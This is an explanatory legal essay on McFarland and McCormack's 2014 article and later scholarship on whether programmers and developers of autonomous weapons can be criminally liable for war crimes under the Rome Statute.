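# McFarland and McCormack on whether developers of autonomous weapons can be liable for war crimes

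## Why look to the developers of an autonomous weapon?

*Mind the Gap* (2014), a law article by Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, examines whether developers of autonomous weapon systems can be liable for war crimes. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. A developer here is anyone who designs, programs, trains or tests the weapon, whether in the armed forces or in a company. The article concludes that developers might be liable, because they now contribute to attacks in ways that earlier weapon makers did not, but that existing statutes and case law may pose significant obstacles. Peretko (2015), in *The Act of Killing*, cites the article for one such obstacle, which is that if engineers finish a weapon in peacetime, their work lacks the overlap in time with an armed conflict that a war crime requires.

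The article is on pages 361 to 385 of volume 90 of *International Law Studies*, which the US Naval War College publishes. McCormack has been on the law faculty of the University of Tasmania. McFarland completed a doctorate on autonomous weapons at Melbourne Law School in 2017 and turned the thesis into a book, *Autonomous weapon systems and the law of armed conflict* (2020). Westphal, in a review of the book, says its main conclusion is that the law of armed conflict "presents no impenetrable barriers" to developing and using these weapons. That conclusion is consistent with the worry in the 2014 article, because an army may be free to use a weapon even if courts would struggle to punish anyone when it kills the wrong people.

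### The weapons and the law

McFarland (2020), in *Is an Autonomous Weapon System Just a Machine?*, describes autonomous weapons as ones that can do some of the job of selecting and attacking targets themselves. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats a definition close to the one above as the predominant view, with variations used by the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition is broad enough to include some equipment that navies and armies have used for decades. It excludes remotely piloted drones, whose crews aim and fire by hand, and "fire and forget" missiles, which home in without help but only on targets that the pilot has already picked.

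Two bodies of law apply when a weapon kills civilians. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions. A breach of these rules is a war crime only if it is serious and a court can punish an individual for it under international criminal law. Ahern (2015), in *International criminal law and autonomous weapons*, describes international criminal law as the system for enforcing humanitarian law. Its central treaty is the Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court and defines the crimes the court can try.

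A prosecutor has to prove that civilians died unlawfully and that the accused is responsible in a way the law recognises. Suppose an officer orders the shelling of a village full of civilians, a gunner fires, and a third man has brought the shells in order to help. The gunner commits the crime, the officer orders it and the supplier assists it. These are different modes of liability, each with its own conditions. Rethinking SLIC, a research project on liability for international crimes, sets out the main modes in the Rome Statute. Article 25 covers people who commit a crime alone, jointly or through another person, and people who aid or abet it. Article 28 adds command responsibility, under which a superior is held responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control.

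The prosecutor must also prove a mental element, the state of mind that makes a harmful act a crime. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) stresses that this standard is narrow and excludes a person who merely foresaw that harm might follow and accepted the risk. Finally, the accused's crime must have a link, called a nexus, to an armed conflict.

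These requirements could create an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes what looks like a war crime but no person is criminally responsible for it. The weapon itself has no state of mind for a court to judge. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, suggests that an autonomous weapon might, for example, sink a cruise ship, destroy a village or bring down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly.

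### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Much of the report's case rested on humanitarian law. It questioned whether a machine could tell civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military gain. It also argued that nobody would answer for the results. Human Rights Watch's *Ban Killer Robots* (2012), the press release for the report, warned of an "accountability gap" and said that holding the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer legally responsible would present "significant challenges". It added that without someone to punish, the law would deter less and victims would go without meaningful justice. The programmer was therefore part of the debate from the start, as one of several people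 who would be hard to convict.

Michael Schmitt, a professor at the Naval War College, replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that this rested on a false premise. He argued that a human can be responsible for an engagement even when no human takes part in it, because somebody must decide how to program the system. "Self-evidently", Schmitt wrote, a person who programmed it to do things that amounted to war crimes would be accountable for them. So would a commander or civilian supervisor who knew, or should have known, about the programming and did nothing to stop the weapon's use.

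Schmitt also criticized *Losing Humanity* for confusing two questions, whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it, whereas biological weapons are unlawful whoever the target is. On this view, most problems with autonomous weapons would come from how they are used. The case Schmitt thought most likely was an operator sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix. That operator has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and a commander who ordered the attack is also liable.

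The reply works well for the cases Schmitt chose, but in each of them somebody has done something plainly wrong. A programmer who writes software to kill civilians intends to kill them. The operator in the second example is easy to prosecute only if the operator knows what the weapon cannot do. Schmitt says much less about a weapon that attacks a bus after developers built it in good faith, it passed its tests, and a commander deployed it with reasonable care. That case worried Human Rights Watch, and calling the programmer's liability self-evident does not resolve it.

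Governments had meanwhile taken up the subject. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, an international coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns called for national moratoria in May, and 117 states agreed in November to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014. *Mind the Gap* also came out in 2014. The next article in the same volume, by Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, favours adapting the existing law and has a section headed "Misguided Calls to Prohibit Autonomous Weapons Per Se".

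McFarland and McCormack describe a spectrum of opinion, from claims of an accountability vacuum and calls for a complete ban to assurances that the weapons raise no new challenges or that the existing framework can adapt. They place themselves at neither end. They take one figure from the list in the press release, the developer, and examine in detail what Schmitt had treated as obvious. Like Schmitt, they look for the human choices behind the machine's behaviour, but they share Human Rights Watch's view that turning those choices into a conviction would be seriously difficult. They conclude cautiously that the complexities of statute and case law "may" present significant obstacles.

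### How control passes to developers

McFarland and McCormack single out developers because, they argue, developers share control over an autonomous weapon's attacks (around pp. 369–370). In an ordinary attack, a soldier makes a series of judgements that humanitarian law regulates: what the object is, whether it is a lawful target, and whether to fire now. In an autonomous weapon, control software makes some of these judgements instead, based on work its developers did months or years earlier. As the weapon operates more autonomously, control over the attack shifts from the operator to the developers. Eventually, as Rethinking SLIC paraphrases page 370, it is no longer reasonable to say that a human operator alone made the decision to strike.

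McFarland and McCormack write that a highly autonomous weapon could "partly or fully displace combat personnel from the roles they have traditionally occupied". It may then be harder to hold those personnel or their commanders legally responsible for what the weapon does. If some of their control has passed to the developers, it is natural to ask whether some of the liability has too.

McFarland gave a fuller account two years later in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016). It argues that the systems which raise legal challenges are those programmed to "make decisions" that the law regulates. An unmanned helicopter that plots its own route to deliver cargo is highly autonomous, but plotting a route, unlike choosing a target, is seldom the kind of decision that leads to a war crimes charge. McFarland uses "decide" to mean only that the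 computer starts an action according to its programming instead of waiting for an operator's command, not that it has anything like human judgement. In a gun turret, for instance, the software signals the motor that swings the barrel round, and the person who wrote the software has determined when it sends that signal.

Machines are not subjects of humanitarian law, and McFarland sees only a remote possibility that they ever will be. People must therefore be responsible for the decision, and McFarland says this responsibility moves from the traditional decision-makers to those "responsible for developing and deploying the system".

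The maker of a rifle determines its range, its accuracy and how often it jams, but the soldier decides whom to shoot. If the soldier shot a farmer after mistaking him for an enemy fighter, a court would ask only about the soldier and whoever gave the orders.

A close-in naval gun such as the Phalanx defends a warship against incoming missiles. It can detect them by features such as speed and altitude, using criteria that someone has fixed in advance, and fire without a sailor choosing each target. The crew still keeps a good deal of control, because the criteria are simple enough to understand before switching the gun on. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same point about older systems in general in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). It says that systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which defend ships and ground forces against air and missile attack, run on fixed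 if-then instructions, so their behaviour can in principle be fully specified. An officer who activates such a system has in effect approved in advance an attack on everything that fits its criteria.

A drone might search an area for tanks and attack whatever its software classifies as one. Instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like, its engineers may have trained the software by showing it many example images with the correct answers until its own answers matched. McFarland notes in the 2016 article that such training is error-prone because the situations a system meets will always differ in some ways from its examples. Suppose the drone mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, destroys it and kills the farmer. The operator chose where and when the drone searched, but developers chose which images to collect, how to label them, how confident the software had to be before it attacked,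 and what tests it had to pass. Those choices shaped the software's judgement of whether an object was a military target, a judgement that soldiers used to make under humanitarian law.

### What commanders keep and what gets lost

The drone example also shows a limit to the argument. Rethinking SLIC distinguishes three stages at which people control an autonomous weapon: when they develop and test it, when a commander decides to activate it, and while it is running, when someone may be able to cancel an attack. If the weapon acts faster than a person can follow, people have little control at the third stage, but the commander still decides whether to activate it. Sending the tank-hunting drone over empty desert is very different from sending it over farmland at harvest time, and the commander makes that choice, not the programmer.

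Schmitt emphasised this, expecting autonomous weapons to attack only targets that meet predetermined criteria, within an area that human operators have set. American policy has kept similar limits. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reads a paragraph of the Pentagon's 2023 directive to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography" (CNAS, 2023). As long as commanders set such bounds, it is more accurate to say that they share control with developers than that they hand it over. The paraphrase of page 370 is consistent with this, since it denies only that the operator *alone* decided. McFarland's later phrase, "developing and deploying", explicitly allows for the commander's role.

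The operator may lose control of an autonomous weapon without anyone else fully gaining it. When a weapon follows a fixed rule, the programmer knows what it will do at least as well as the crew does. That may not be true of a trained system. Justice in Conflict points out that even the developers of many advanced AI systems cannot fully explain how a given output came about. The engineers of the tank-hunting drone shaped how it would classify everything it met, but they may not have foreseen that it would mistake a harvester for a tank. The mental element depends mostly on such foresight, so the argument from control is a good reason to investigate developers but a much weaker reason to think them guilty.

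The word "developers" also covers many people. Ahern considers it overly simplistic to say that the programmer ought to be liable, while calling this the most intuitive response. On a large project, one team gathers the images, a contractor labels them, another group trains the software, an engineer sets the confidence threshold and a test unit signs off the result, all to requirements that a military customer wrote. Together these people may control more of the attack than the operator does, but any one of them may control very little and may never have seen the part of the system that failed. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, so a prosecutor who wanted to base a case on the developers' control would have to pick one of these people and show how that person's own work and state of mind made them a party to the crime.

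## How could a developer be convicted, and what stands in the way?

The charge against any developer must name a particular war crime. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, mainly uses the crime of attacking civilians. To prove it, the prosecutor must show that the accused directed an attack at civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting, and intended them to be its object. The prosecutor must also prove that the attack was connected to an armed conflict and that the accused was aware of the facts that established the conflict. Another possible charge is killing a protected person, which the Rome Statute calls wilful killing in a war between states and murder in other armed conflicts.

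Developers seldom fit these definitions neatly, because someone else launches the attack. A prosecutor would therefore look to modes of liability that cover people less directly involved in the crime. McFarland and McCormack discuss several and give most attention to aiding and abetting.

### Committing the crime

Under Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, someone who commits a crime alone must personally carry out its material elements. For an unlawful attack, this means personally carrying out the attack. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta examines what attacking consists of when the weapon itself finds and engages the target.

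Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's weapon so that it will strike hospitals and shelters. If a court accepted the tampering as an "attack", though writing code in an office does not look much like one, the specialist could be a direct perpetrator who used the weapon as a tool. The same reasoning would cover a developer who hid an instruction in the weapon's software to kill civilians.

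McFarland and McCormack treat the malicious programmer as someone who commits the crime through another person (p. 375), according to McDougall. The soldier who activates the weapon does not know what is in it, so the programmer uses the soldier as an innocent instrument. If officers knew of the plan and had agreed to it, they and the programmer would commit the crime jointly. The International Criminal Court requires a joint perpetrator's contribution to be essential, meaning that the plan would have failed without it.

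Rethinking SLIC points out that committing a crime through another person requires controlling that person's will, and that a weapon cannot be the other person. Coco agrees about the weapon but thinks the classification matters little, because a human who uses it to kill civilians is a perpetrator either way.

The bigger limitation is that such developers are probably rare. Winter (2021) argues in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* that programmers have little to gain from making a weapon break the law and that their colleagues would probably notice the code.

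### Assisting someone else's crime

Aiding and abetting seems to better describe what a weapon supplier might do wrong. Article 25(3)(c) expressly includes providing the means for a crime. Under the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal and similar courts, the help must have a substantial effect on the crime, but the helper and the perpetrator need no prior agreement.

A well-known precedent is the Zyklon B case. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, who owned a pest-control firm, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The firm had supplied concentration camps with Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide that the SS used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. The defendants argued that they had thought the gas was meant for disinfection. The prosecution had to prove that the SS had killed Allied nationals with the gas, that the firm had supplied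 it, and that the accused knew about this use. It did not have to prove that they wanted anyone killed.

The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher and sentenced them to death, but acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, had explained that even if Drosihn knew about the killings, he was not guilty unless he had been in a position to influence or prevent the deliveries.

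Winter cites page 370 of McFarland and McCormack's article for a comparison between these suppliers and software developers, and reads the comparison as assuming that the law would treat the two similarly. Even if they made that assumption, McDougall reports that they conclude later in the article that prosecutions of developers for aiding and abetting are unlikely to succeed under current law.

Tesch's conviction shows that someone who sells a product with lawful uses can be guilty of what a customer does with it. But Tesch's customer planned murder, and the court found that Tesch knew. An army whose drone mistakes a combine harvester for a tank has no such plan. A closer parallel would be a company that learns an army is sending its drones to attack villages and keeps supplying software updates. Even then, Drosihn's acquittal would help a junior engineer who knew about the attacks but had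 no say over the updates.

Winter rejects the comparison on a different ground. In the 1999 *Tadić* case, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal described an aider and abettor as someone whose acts are "specifically directed" to assist a specific crime. Developers hardly ever direct their work towards a particular war crime, so Winter concludes that aiding and abetting will not apply to them in most cases, if not all.

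The tribunal's later judgments undermine this objection. According to *Aid Specifically Directed to Facilitate War Crimes*, there was little doubt until 2013 that international tribunals could convict suppliers who made a meaningful contribution and knew that the perpetrators would use it for crimes against civilians. In February of that year the appeals chamber acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav Army's general staff who had sent soldiers and supplies to Bosnian Serb forces. The judges held that aiding and abetting requires specific direction, because help for an army's general war effort is not automatically help for its crimes. Under that rule, a company that supplied an army with drones for ordinary combat would have had a strong defence.

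The rule lasted less than a year at the tribunal. In January 2014, the appeals chamber held in *Šainović* that customary international law does not require specific direction. In December 2015, the chamber overturned the acquittals of two Serbian state security officials, Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, and ordered a retrial, partly because the trial judges had required specific direction. Winter's 2021 article relies on the 1999 passage from *Tadić*, which the judges wrote to contrast aiding and abetting with joint criminal enterprise, the tribunal's doctrine for groups that share a criminal purpose.

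After *Šainović*, a developer who knowingly made a substantial contribution to a crime could in principle be liable under the tribunal's law. The International Criminal Court, however, applies the Rome Statute, which requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The tribunal's change of course on specific direction did not affect this requirement, because specific direction concerned whether the supplier had aimed the help at a crime, while purpose concerns the supplier's state of mind.

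McFarland and McCormack consider the purpose requirement the most serious obstacle. A prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew what the perpetrator intended, knew the work would help, and acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime (p. 380). A company that sold drones to an army it knew to be murdering civilians could reply that its purpose was to make money. Tesch could have said the same, but that would not have been a defense under the test used in his 1946 trial. Coco notes that the helper need not share every part of the perpetrator's intent, but must still intend to assist the crime. Courts have not been consistent on such questions. *Foreign Assistance Complicity* (2016), which traces the precedents back to Nuremberg, considers some indeterminacy inevitable.

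More basically, a developer can aid and abet a war crime only if someone else commits one. Suppose an officer reasonably believes that the tank-hunting drone works and sends it out, and it kills a farmer. The officer has not committed a war crime and the drone cannot commit one, so there is no crime for the developer to have aided. McFarland and McCormack suggest clarifying the mental element for developers (p. 384), but, as McDougall objects, that would still leave no principal perpetrator. A developer therefore could not be convicted of aiding and abetting in the case that most worries people who fear an accountability gap.

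### Contributing to a group's crime

Article 25(3)(d) covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Because knowledge is enough, Rethinking SLIC's *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court* questions how much the purpose requirement in the neighbouring paragraph would matter to an arms dealer.

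In 2014 the court used this provision to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, of contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro, in part by helping the attackers to obtain arms. Coco suggests that the provision could also cover a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system knowing that the client intends to use it for crimes. The provision therefore fits the company that keeps updating drones for an army that attacks villages better than aiding and abetting does. It would not make the developer liable for the farmer's death, because an army that is trying to hit tanks has no criminal purpose for the developer to know about.

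### Command responsibility

Article 28 applies only to superiors with effective control over the people who commit the crime, and a software company does not command the soldiers who use its products. A prosecutor also cannot treat the weapon as the subordinate. Spadaro argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that command responsibility presupposes a relationship between people, and that controlling a weapon is different from controlling a person.

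A manager at the company might still be liable under Article 28. If a programmer deliberately made a weapon attack civilians, the manager could be liable for doing nothing despite knowing about it or consciously disregarding information that clearly indicated it. This test is harder to meet than the one for military commanders, who can be liable because they should have known. In either case, the prosecutor must first show that a subordinate is guilty.

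### Work done before the war

Most programming finishes before the relevant conflict starts. McFarland and McCormack therefore expect prosecutors to struggle with the nexus, the required link between a developer's conduct and an armed conflict (pp. 372–374), and Peretko sees a preliminary bar to prosecuting developers at all. Rethinking SLIC adds that the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret it strictly in the defendant's favour, which limits how broadly they could read the nexus requirement.

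The problem is most serious for a developer accused of committing the crime alone. If the relevant conduct is the programming and there was no war at the time, the developer cannot have been aware of facts that established one. A prosecutor might reply that the relevant conduct is the eventual attack, much as someone who sets a time bomb commits murder when it goes off. That argument is easier to make if the developer acts through an unwitting soldier, because the soldier launches the attack during the conflict.

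For aiding and abetting, it is the perpetrator's crime that needs a nexus to the armed conflict, and that crime happens in wartime. According to McDougall's summary, McFarland and McCormack raise a different doubt, which is that the law has not clearly recognised that a person can aid a crime before it occurs (pp. 375–377). This looks too pessimistic, because some help, such as supplying ammunition for an attack, has to come before the crime. Coco cites judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal from 2001 and 2004 for the view that assistance can be remote from the crime in both time and place. The 2004 judgment, in the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, accepted that help may come before, during or after the crime.

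But those cases did not involve help given years before a war, and a long gap makes the mental element much harder to prove. An engineer who finishes a targeting system for an army at peace can hardly have the purpose of facilitating a massacre in a war that nobody has started. So the law does not rule out convicting a peacetime developer of aiding and abetting, but the facts will often not support it.

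The timing problem does not arise if developers keep working during the war, for instance by retraining a drone's software on footage from the front. For other cases, McFarland and McCormack suggest amending or reinterpreting the nexus requirement to cover preparation before a conflict, as long as the crime is completed during one (p. 384).

### How certain must the developer be?

Under Article 30, a person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the *Katanga* judgment, the court interpreted those words to mean virtual certainty. The accused must find it "nigh on impossible" to imagine that the consequence will not follow. The judges also confirmed that accepting a foreseen risk (dolus eventualis) is not enough.

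A hypothetical case shows how demanding the requirements for conviction are. A company builds a drone to attack military vehicles, an army uses it in a war, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. Three versions of the case differ in what the programmer knew.

**The programmer deliberately made civilian buses a target.** The programmer meant the drone to attack civilians, so intent is not in doubt. If the soldiers did not know this, the programmer committed the crime through another person or, in Coco's view, directly. The defence could still dispute the nexus with an armed conflict if the programmer wrote the code in peacetime. Investigators would also have to find out who wrote the code, which McDougall expects to be difficult on such a complex project.

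The programmer shipped a classifier known to misidentify civilians as military targets in 0.5% of attacks. If the army carries out 1,000 attacks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is about 99.3% (1 − 0.995^1000), and the expected number is five. The programmer can therefore be almost sure that the drone will attack civilians at some point, but can't predict when.

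The prosecution could argue that this is virtual certainty. A terrorist who leaves a bomb in a station does not know who will walk past it, and no court would accept that as a defence. The prosecution could say the same of a programmer who did not know which bus the drone would hit. Coco accepts that a court can infer intent when someone deploys a system knowing that it will inevitably cause unlawful consequences.

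For the crime of attacking civilians, this argument probably fails on the wording of the law. The *Katanga* judges treated the civilian object of the attack as part of the conduct, not a consequence. The accused must therefore mean to attack civilians, and virtual certainty that it will happen is not enough. This programmer meant the drone to attack military vehicles. *Katanga* does allow judges to infer an intention to attack civilians from the use of indiscriminate weapons, especially when the damage to civilians is severe. But it would be hard to draw that inference from a weapon that identifies its targets correctly 99.5% of the time.

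The argument is stronger for murder or wilful killing, because death is a consequence and virtual certainty about a consequence can count as intent. But the programmer would be charged with the deaths on this bus, and before this attack the chance of an error was one in 200. An error becomes virtually certain over enough attacks, but relying on that total would make guilt depend on how often the army uses the drone. Over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one error is only about 39%. The same reasoning would also make generals murderers, which the law does not do, because any army that fights for long enough can be virtually certain that its soldiers will kill some civilians by mistake. McDougall argues that a weapon can be lawful without being right every time, provided that its errors resemble those that people make in hard cases.

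Statistical knowledge of this kind is therefore probably not intent under the Rome Statute. It is closer to recklessness, which some other bodies of law accept. Crootof notes that war crimes must generally be "willful", and that for some violations this includes recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal took that approach to attacks on civilians. But recklessness usually means taking a risk that is both substantial and unjustified, and the soldiers the drone replaces might have a worse record than 0.5%. The risk would be much harder to justify if the programmer had hidden the figure from the army, because commanders who knew it could have kept the drone away from roads that buses use.

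**The programmer did not know about the fault.** The drone had passed its tests, but something, perhaps the bus's colour or the angle of the sun, made the software classify the bus as an armoured vehicle. The programmer neither intended this nor knew it would happen. Even if another week of testing would have exposed the fault, the programmer was at most negligent, and Article 30 excludes negligence. If the soldiers also had good reason to trust the drone, they have not committed a war crime either, so the programmer cannot have aided one.

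## Do later legal theories reach developers?

Since 2014, several lawyers have looked for ways around these obstacles. Some build on McFarland and McCormack's article, and others address the same question without citing it.

### Joining a criminal plan

Winter cites McFarland and McCormack on the shift of control from operators to developers and on the number of teams needed to build an autonomous weapon. Winter rejects the usual modes of liability, then turns to joint criminal enterprise. In its basic form, this doctrine makes members of a group liable for crimes they planned together. Its third form also covers crimes that nobody agreed on but that the plan made foreseeable.

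One example is the case of Milomir Stakić, a leading official in the Bosnian municipality of Prijedor who took part in a plan to drive Muslims and Croats out of the area. The local authorities formed a platoon, largely of convicted criminals, to transport Muslim prisoners. The Yugoslavia tribunal's judges reasoned that anyone who knew this must have accepted that prisoners were likely to suffer grave harm or death. They held Stakić responsible for the killings even though killing was not part of the plan.

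Winter divides the doctrine into five requirements:

1. The accused shared a common purpose with the person who committed the crime.
2. That person committed a crime outside the common purpose.
3. The crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the purpose.
4. The accused was aware that the crime was a possible consequence.
5. The accused acted to further the purpose.

Winter argues that what courts presume about foreseeability should depend on the developer's employer. Courts should presume that programmers in the armed forces could foresee the crimes, because they probably know what the operation is for. Courts should presume that programmers at general software companies could not, because their work may end up in a weapon without their knowledge. Winter proposes no presumption either way for defence contractors, because a contractor on secondment to a defence ministry is in a very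 different position from a freelancer.

Whether programmers knew that their work might lead to a crime depends on which part of the system they worked on. Someone who wrote software for navigation or fuel monitoring probably did not, but someone who taught the weapon to recognise uniforms, or to estimate civilian harm, would know its weaknesses at first hand. Winter gives the example of a weeding robot that can fail to recognise a weed because a beetle has eaten one of its leaves. The accused's contribution must be significant but need not be unlawful in itself, so writing code can be enough. The theory could therefore apply to military and contractor programmers who work on targeting, but would not apply to most commercial ones.

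To find out who wrote what, Winter suggests fitting the weapons with recorders and keeping lists of everyone who contributed to them, like film credits.

The theory applies to developers if the plan is criminal from the start. Suppose an army sets out to expel a minority from a province by burning their houses with drones. A programmer who builds the targeting software knows the plan and realises that some families will refuse to leave. If an operator kills a family by burning a house he knows they are in, the programmer could be guilty of the killings as well as the expulsion.

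An ordinary weapons programme has no such plan. Winter accepts that the common purpose must itself be criminal, and that a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough. But the purpose Winter suggests for military programmers is preparing "to engage enemy forces in a conflict of some sort", which is not a crime. Winter's other examples, an unlawful occupation and a targeted killing, don't necessarily establish a criminal purpose either, since the Yugoslavia tribunal had no power to try anyone for aggression and some targeted killings are lawful.

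The prosecutor must also prove that someone else committed the further crime. Winter writes that an accidental violation could count as that crime, but that the court must still establish the commander's mental element. As with aiding and abetting, the case against the programmer would therefore fail if the officer had reasonably trusted the drone.

Winter acknowledges that the International Criminal Court does not accept the third form of joint criminal enterprise, but argues that customary law should accept it. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, point out that the court set up to try Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia also refused to apply this form, holding that it was not part of customary law in 1975.

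In a 2019 chapter, Daniele Amoroso and Benedetta Giordano had already objected to using the doctrine against programmers. They called it "very close to a criterion of 'guilt by association'". They also pointed out that humanitarian law does not forbid soldiers to accept a risk of civilian casualties. A commander who orders a strike near a town accepts such a risk and may be acting lawfully.

Winter replies that awareness of a risk is only one of the five requirements, and that the shared purpose and the decision to continue despite the risk add to the programmer's guilt. This is a good answer in the expulsion case, where the programmer has joined a crime, but it fails when the programmer joins a lawful project and is at fault only for accepting a risk. Winter also argues that international law has convicted too few people, citing the International Criminal Court's ten convictions. That may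 be a reason to investigate more cases, but it does not make any particular programmer guilty.

### Causing an unlawful attack

Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, asks whether programmers cause the harm at all. Bo cites McFarland and McCormack for the view that programmers can control a weapon's particular actions as well as its general range of behaviour.

The chapter compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars. In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US safety investigators found failings by both the company and the safety driver, who was allegedly streaming television at the time. Prosecutors charged the driver, but the criminal investigation of Uber ended without charges. Bo sees this as an example of a tendency to look for fault in users and overlook programmers.

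Lawyers usually begin with a "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the accused's conduct. For a complex weapon, this test covers too many people. If the tank-hunting drone could not fly without its battery software, whoever wrote that software is a "but for" cause of every death the drone causes. Bo draws on theories from national criminal law to narrow the test, requiring that the programmer could understand and foresee the risk and that preventing it was part of the programmer's job. These requirements would normally exclude the person who wrote the battery software, but might not exclude the engineer who set the drone's confidence threshold.

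Bo then applies these ideas to different ways in which a weapon can fail.

If a weapon misidentifies a target because its algorithm was inadequately designed, its programmers may be responsible. Rules that depend on context, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, are difficult to turn into code. Bo expects programmers to need help from military lawyers and operators.

The data may be bad because someone other than the programmers labelled the training images wrongly, or because smoke or camouflage spoiled it. Bo generally treats errors that programmers could not foresee as outside their control. The chapter assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of data to have a duty to guard against its failures, though this could change.

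This assumption seems too generous to programmers. Engineers routinely test trained systems on examples kept out of the training data. If those tests show that the drone mistakes combine harvesters for tanks, its programmers can foresee another such mistake, whether the cause is a wrong label or a bad design.

Programmers may share control of a weapon with the people who use it. An army might ask programmers to update the software or change the target criteria shortly before or even during an attack. The programmers would then be better able to foresee what could go wrong in that attack.

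**Hacking and other interference.** An enemy might feed the weapon false data or disguise a target. The programmer's responsibility depends on whether the interference was foreseeable and whether the weapon could have been protected against it. Bo does not hold programmers responsible for failed communications, or for changes in enemy tactics that were hard to foresee.

Bo also addresses the problem of work done before a war. Programmers may upgrade a weapon during the fighting. Even if they do not, Bo suggests that their control can continue until their decisions take effect on the battlefield, so their peacetime work could still have a nexus to the conflict.

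Bo considers programmers only as perpetrators, alone or jointly, and leaves out assistance because it would need a separate analysis. This choice matters a lot because a perpetrator can be guilty even if nobody else is, so the officer's innocence would not automatically protect the programmer of the tank-hunting drone.

But the programmer must also have the mental element for the crime. Many countries punish negligent homicide, so a careless programmer of a self-driving car could be guilty of that, but Bo accepts that negligence cannot make a programmer guilty of a war crime. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can be enough under the Rome Statute, and Bo warns that excluding it would rule out convicting programmers in most of the expected cases. After *Katanga*, the International Criminal Court probably does exclude it. The court could therefore find that an engineer caused the farmer's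 death by setting the threshold too low and still have to acquit.

### Treating software as a subordinate or an accomplice

Scharf and Bazzy do not cite McFarland and McCormack. They write mainly about decision-support systems, which recommend targets to a person who makes the final decision. They reject some scholars' proposal to solve the problem with strict liability, which means convicting people without proof of fault. Instead, they want judges to adapt two existing doctrines.

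Under their version of command responsibility, an AI system is a "digital subordinate". Commanders must train their subordinates, step in to prevent violations and discipline those who commit them. For software, training would mean designing it to comply with humanitarian law, testing it and correcting its errors. Discipline would fall on the people responsible, since punishing a computer makes no sense.

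Scharf and Bazzy extend this duty well beyond the army because, like McFarland and McCormack, they think some control over targeting has passed to designers. On this view, developers, procurement officers and operators are each in effect commanders of part of the system. They could be liable if they should have known about the system's violations, even if they did not.

The proposal accurately describes where the influence lies, but it does not fit Article 28, which requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. Even if software were called a subordinate, it would not have committed a crime, because, as Scharf and Bazzy themselves say, AI lacks the capacity for intent. They also cite an article by Guido Acquaviva on the difficulty of applying to autonomous weapons a doctrine designed for human subordinates.

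Developers would also need effective control, which Scharf and Bazzy define as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Most engineers cannot stop a strike after their company has delivered the weapon, and may never hear about it. A company that runs the software on its own servers might be able to switch it off, which would give it some power to prevent an attack, but that is different from having authority over the people who fight. Justice in Conflict considers effective control nearly impossible to demonstrate even for commanders once a weapon operates without any human input.

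Article 28 also weakens the claim that developers could be liable because they should have known. It reserves that standard for military commanders and people who effectively act as such. Even if a court accepted that employees of a software company were superiors, most of them would fall under the stricter test for civilians.

The other proposal treats AI as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who contributed to it as accessories. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the conviction of Germain Katanga for contributing to the attack on Bogoro. They read the judgment as allowing liability for knowingly contributing to a violent system with foreseeable results. They argue that a similar approach could make developers liable if they know that their software carries a substantial risk of unlawful harm, and in some passages they would include developers who only should have known.

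*Katanga* does not support going that far. The defendant knew that a militia intended to commit crimes, whereas a targeting system has no intentions that its developers could know about. The same judges held that even accepting a foreseen risk is not enough for intent, let alone failing to notice one.

Scharf and Bazzy are more convincing when they worry about encouraging ignorance. If liability depends on what developers know, a company that measures how often its drone attacks civilians gives prosecutors evidence that it could have avoided creating by never checking. A rule based on what developers should have known would remove this advantage. But the Rome Statute would need new wording to support such a rule for civilian developers, and Scharf and Bazzy want to avoid a new treaty. They fear that governments would refuse to sign one or would use the negotiations to weaken the Geneva Conventions.

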